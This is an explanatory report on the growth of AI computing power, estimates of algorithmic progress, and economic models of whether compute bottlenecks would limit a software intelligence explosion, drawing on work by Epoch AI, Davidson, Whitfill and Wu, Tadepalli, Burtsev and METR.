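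Construction delays are more visible at individual sites. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's 2026 findings, forecasts that no data centre will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record for size will return to its earlier trend in late 2027 or early 2028. This would be a pause, whereas the lead-time argument predicts delays that keep getting longer.

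### Why growth has slowed since 2023

Sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most of the difference comes from spending. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI revenue rose more than fourfold in 2023 and later grew about 70% a year. Dividing the growth in computing power by the growth in Nvidia's revenue implies that computing power per dollar improved roughly 1.5-fold a year in both periods. This estimate is crude because Nvidia is only part of the market, but it suggests that slower progress in chip design did not cause the slowdown.

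The 2023 rate is also a poor baseline because the market was still small enough to quadruple in a year. Including the surge that followed ChatGPT's release makes long-term growth look faster. For example, Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Rate limits on packaging and memory also held back sales. The slowdown therefore looks mainly like the end of an unusual surge, and factory capacity is preventing another one. Production is still growing quickly, so the slowdown is not evidence of a quantity limit.

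### When the leading developers run out of room

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80% after five. They could sustain that growth for less time if Google, Meta and xAI expanded just as fast.

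After that, they could grow only as fast as total capacity. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

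OpenAI's plans imply some slowing in its growth. Epoch AI reports that the company's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW and then to 1.9 GW. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, growth would average 2.5-fold a year over 2026 and 2027.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts a much sharper change, with training computation growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, another increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. If training computation now grows 4.5-fold a year, its growth would fall to about 1.5-fold a year. Better chips could provide most of that growth even if spending stopped rising, since computing per dollar has improved by about 40% a year.

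## Whether better algorithms can make up for slower hardware growth

If training computation grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, software efficiency would have to grow about ninefold a year, instead of the roughly threefold usually estimated, to keep effective compute growing at the same pace. Some researchers think AI systems will soon do enough of the research to make that possible. Others think software improved so quickly only because computing power was growing too, in which case a hardware slowdown would also slow software progress.

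### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The standard measure of algorithmic progress is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. Researchers can rarely measure it directly for leading models, so they usually take the improvement across many models, subtract what growth in training computation explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Errors in the training computation figures therefore distort the result, and those figures have been especially uncertain since 2024.

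*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates of how much more efficient AI software becomes each year. For pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, the usual figure is threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Estimates for the whole development process, including later training, run from 3.5-fold to tenfold, with the highest from an Epoch AI analysis of February 2026. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a wider range of published estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over a decade, threefold yearly progress makes software about 59,000 times as efficient, while tenfold progress makes it 10 billion times as efficient.

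*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies threefold yearly software progress by a 1.5-fold gain in computing per dollar and 2.5-fold growth in investment. The result is about 11-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which the paper rounds down to tenfold. Software accounts for about 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The threefold estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed one improvement at a time to see how much more computation the model needed. Most improvements individually reduced the computation needed by less than half.

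The tested improvements, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes outside these tests, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Scale accounts for most of the gap. A model's error, above a floor that no model can get below, falls as a power of the training computation C. If the LSTM's error falls as C^(−a) and the transformer's as C^(−b), the gain from switching is proportional to

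C^(1 − a/b).

When b is larger than a, the gain grows with the size of the training run. If a were three-quarters of b, for example, the gain would rise tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in computation. In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain.

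They found a further 3.7-fold gain from better balancing model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that total came from the two changes that matter more in large runs. Over 11 years, the 3,360-fold gain averages 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the original 22,000-fold figure.

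If this is right, developers who lost hardware growth would also lose much of their software progress. They would also find new methods more slowly, because a method that helps only in large runs can look unimpressive in a small test.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all used the same efficient design. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grew 63% a year, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stayed constant at twofold. A high rate of progress against an obsolete design is therefore a poor guide to how much next year's methods will improve on this year's.

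The extrapolation is the weak point of this work. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the exponents would change the result considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found negligible changes in the exponents, but it relied on fitting curves to published results. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly, which is better evidence on this point. They covered nothing after 2023, including the reasoning models that have driven much recent progress.

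Cunningham and colleagues agree that algorithmic progress has favoured large runs but offer a less pessimistic explanation. Developers expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. If computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount. Some evidence suggests that such methods exist. The computation needed to match GPT-2's pre-training performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, although GPT-2 is small by current standards.

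Most forecasts ignore the possibility that a software improvement helps more at some scales than at others. *GATE*, for instance, assumes that each improvement is equally useful at every scale, which Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations.

### Can research effort replace computing power?

Software research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and computing power to test them. The dispute is about what happens when thinking becomes abundant and computing power does not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the rate of improvement in algorithms, dA/dt, as

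dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of existing algorithms, K is research computing power and L is research labour, human or AI. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, λ allows for duplicated work when many researchers run in parallel, and θ is a constant. F combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

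This is a constant-elasticity production function. The weight γ sets the relative importance of computing power, and the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, adding more of one input doesn't help without more of the other, while a very large σ means that either input can be used in place of the other.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to

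F = 2KL / (K + L).

If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, F approaches 2, so adding research labour can at most double research output. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL), which has no upper limit. The table shows research output for fixed computing power.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
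| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

With equal weights and an elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This is about 5 at an elasticity of 0.7, a published estimate for American manufacturing, and 32 at 0.83. A small error in σ therefore changes the ceiling a lot when σ is close to 1.

Even a low ceiling leaves some room to compensate for slower hardware growth. Suppose λ is 1 and software now improves threefold a year. Doubling research output would double the growth rate, so software would improve ninefold a year. That would just offset a slowdown in the growth of training computation from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year. This is a best case, because ideas usually get harder to find and parallel researchers duplicate work. The offset also could not last, since further research labour would add nothing.

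Many researchers are more interested in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating rate without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this requires φ to be above 1. They find that implausible, because progress would then accelerate explosively even with a fixed team of human researchers. If σ is above 1, φ + λ only has to exceed 1, which earlier studies found possible.

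### Evidence from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the laboratories responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that would suggest computing power and researchers are good substitutes, while a steady ratio would suggest they are complements. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

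They then tried a version in which researchers need large experiments. Researchers may learn little about the next leading model from a test on a tiny one, so this version divides research computing power by the computation used in the laboratory's own training runs. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

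The results conflict because the price of computation fell while the price of a large experiment rose, as training runs grew faster than computation became cheaper. In both versions, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the analysis uses the falling price of computation, that growing share implies that laboratories were substituting computing for other things, but if it uses the rising price of a large experiment, it implies that they could not do without computing.

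The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. An error of the same factor every year would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong.

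The first result is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300 times the present research output. That would still allow a very large acceleration, so for the next few years the difference between 0.89 and 0.5 matters more than whether the elasticity is slightly above or below 1.

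### Davidson's reply

A few months earlier, Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) had answered the argument that algorithmic progress requires large experiments. It suggests that researchers might learn enough from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's computing power. The past decade also seems to be evidence against the argument. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer experiments at the leading scale, yet algorithmic progress did not slow as it should have if those experiments were essential.

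Davidson adds that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same hardware, so its effective computing power is not fixed.

Davidson gives several further reasons to distrust elasticities from other industries. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They reflect the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the best would make progress six times as fast. Long-run elasticities also tend to be higher because industries reorganise over time to use whatever has become plentiful, and AI researchers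 might do this within weeks.

Economists' estimates imply that unlimited research labour would speed up AI software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. Davidson considers a factor below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If σ is in that range, a shortage of computing power would hardly matter until research labour had grown by around five orders of magnitude. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, defined as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

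The historical argument is Davidson's best reply to Whitfill and Wu, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken it. If much of the measured progress came from running transformers at larger scale, algorithms could appear to improve steadily while large experiments became scarcer, as long as training runs kept growing. The historical record is weak evidence about progress under a fixed supply of computing power. The opinion that ceilings below tenfold are implausible is based on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and nobody has tested it.

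METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the closest thing to a test. It let AI agents search for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% gain in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, so more AI labour of that quality would not have helped much. The test covers one narrow task, and progress might continue for longer with better agents.

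### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress

Two studies from autumn 2026 estimate how close AI research is to accelerating without extra computing power or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if a one-point improvement on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. They base this threshold on a gain of about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in training computation, and they assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year.

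Cunningham and colleagues then compare two Anthropic models released more than a year apart. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9%. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the effect of each point is growing, so the threshold may not be far off.

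*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves the question more open. In its model, AI has to become more efficient and learn to do more research tasks at the same time. If it only became more efficient, the tasks it could not do would limit overall progress. If it only learned to do more tasks, a fixed supply of chips would have to be split among them, leaving less computing power for each. Progress accelerates if both efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

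Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 3.45 doublings on the capability side (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 on the efficiency side (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, ranging from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The disagreement over whether software improves threefold or tenfold a year is therefore also the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion.

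The 49% figure accounts for the computing power that runs AI researchers, but Tadepalli does not model the computing power for their experiments or for training new models, which is the constraint at the centre of the dispute. Including it could only make an explosion less likely.

### How far software could go

A separate question is how much better software could ever become. Forethought estimates the room for growth in effective compute from each of three sources:

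| Source | Room for growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 OOMs | comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | about 6 OOMs | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 OOMs | available solar energy |

Together they come to about 23 OOMs, or 32 if industry could capture all of the sun's energy. The production figure assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. AI has already used some of that room, since Forethought put its share of electricity at 0.1% to 0.3%, while the IEA's figures imply it was around 0.5% in 2025.

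Forethought puts the possible improvement in software at 9 to 15 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with a midpoint of 12. It estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning, and assumed in March 2025 that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If GPT-6 learned about as much in total as a person does, people would be about 5 OOMs more efficient learners, so software should be able to improve by at least that much. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on the brain itself, an estimate from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The brain leaves room for improvement because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints.

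This second step is the weakest. It supplies more than half of the total, its range spans a factor of a million, and no system has learned more efficiently than a brain by close to that margin. The first step also has problems, because it assumes that an operation in a brain and one on a chip are equally useful, and it ignores whatever evolution built into the brain before learning began. It also needs updating, because the estimated training computation for GPT-6 Astra is about 100 times less than Forethought assumed. If that model is as capable as Forethought expected GPT-6 to be, the first step shrinks to about 3 OOMs and the midpoint to about 10.

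Even 10 orders of magnitude would leave a great deal of room for better algorithms, but the size of that room doesn't determine how quickly progress could be made. Improving by 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years at threefold progress a year, or 12 years at tenfold. If the production function has an elasticity of 0.5, it would take more than 12 years even with unlimited research labour and even if ideas never became harder to find.

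The three sources also differ in how quickly they can take effect. A laboratory can run a new algorithm on the chips it already has. A better chip design must first be fabricated, and higher production has to wait for factories and power stations, whether people or robots build them. Software improvements also take time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies the months needed to train each new model as a second major obstacle, alongside fixed computing power, though it finds plausible ways around both.

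### When software gets ahead of hardware

Software research could also produce a design that nobody has enough hardware to run. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this by separating the capability that software makes possible from the capability that developers can deploy. They can deploy a system only if the physical infrastructure can supply the computing power it requires.

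The model has two milestones: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, and superintelligence, which is far more capable. Physical headroom is the available computing power divided by the amount that AGI requires, at the moment software makes AGI possible. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that physical capacity grows about 28% a year. In the main scenario, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from one milestone to the other. Burtsev's formulas then give these results:

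| Physical headroom | Delay before AGI | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 11.8 years |
| 2 | none | 15.6 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 18.4 years |

These inputs are illustrations, not estimates, and nobody knows how much computing power either milestone would take. The assumed growth in capacity is far below the present rate. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about 100-fold in five years, and hardware would not delay superintelligence in any of the three cases.

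Existing chips limit a sudden software advance much more than a gradual one, unless the advance also reduces the computing power that each level of capability needs. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year. Physical capacity growing 2.5-fold a year would rise by only about 50% in that time. With a headroom of 8, developers would have to wait about 2.8 years to run the superintelligent system.

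### Forecasts with slower growth in computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay particular milestones. They used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 50% reliability, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

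One model assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on the computing power available for experiments. If that computing power grows at a steady rate, algorithms improve at a proportional rate, and the time horizon grows in proportion too. Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore halve that of the time horizon, which would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

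Whitfill and colleagues estimated future computing power from OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

These delays are probably too long, because the model assumes that research labour cannot substitute for computing power at all. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected a milder effect, with limits on computing slowing the growth of time horizons somewhat and developers partly compensating by investing more in algorithms. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

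The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month. At the historical rate, those doublings would take 4.8 years. But Tadepalli reports that time horizons have been doubling every four to seven months. At four months each, eight doublings would take 2.7 years, and AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only later, harder milestones.
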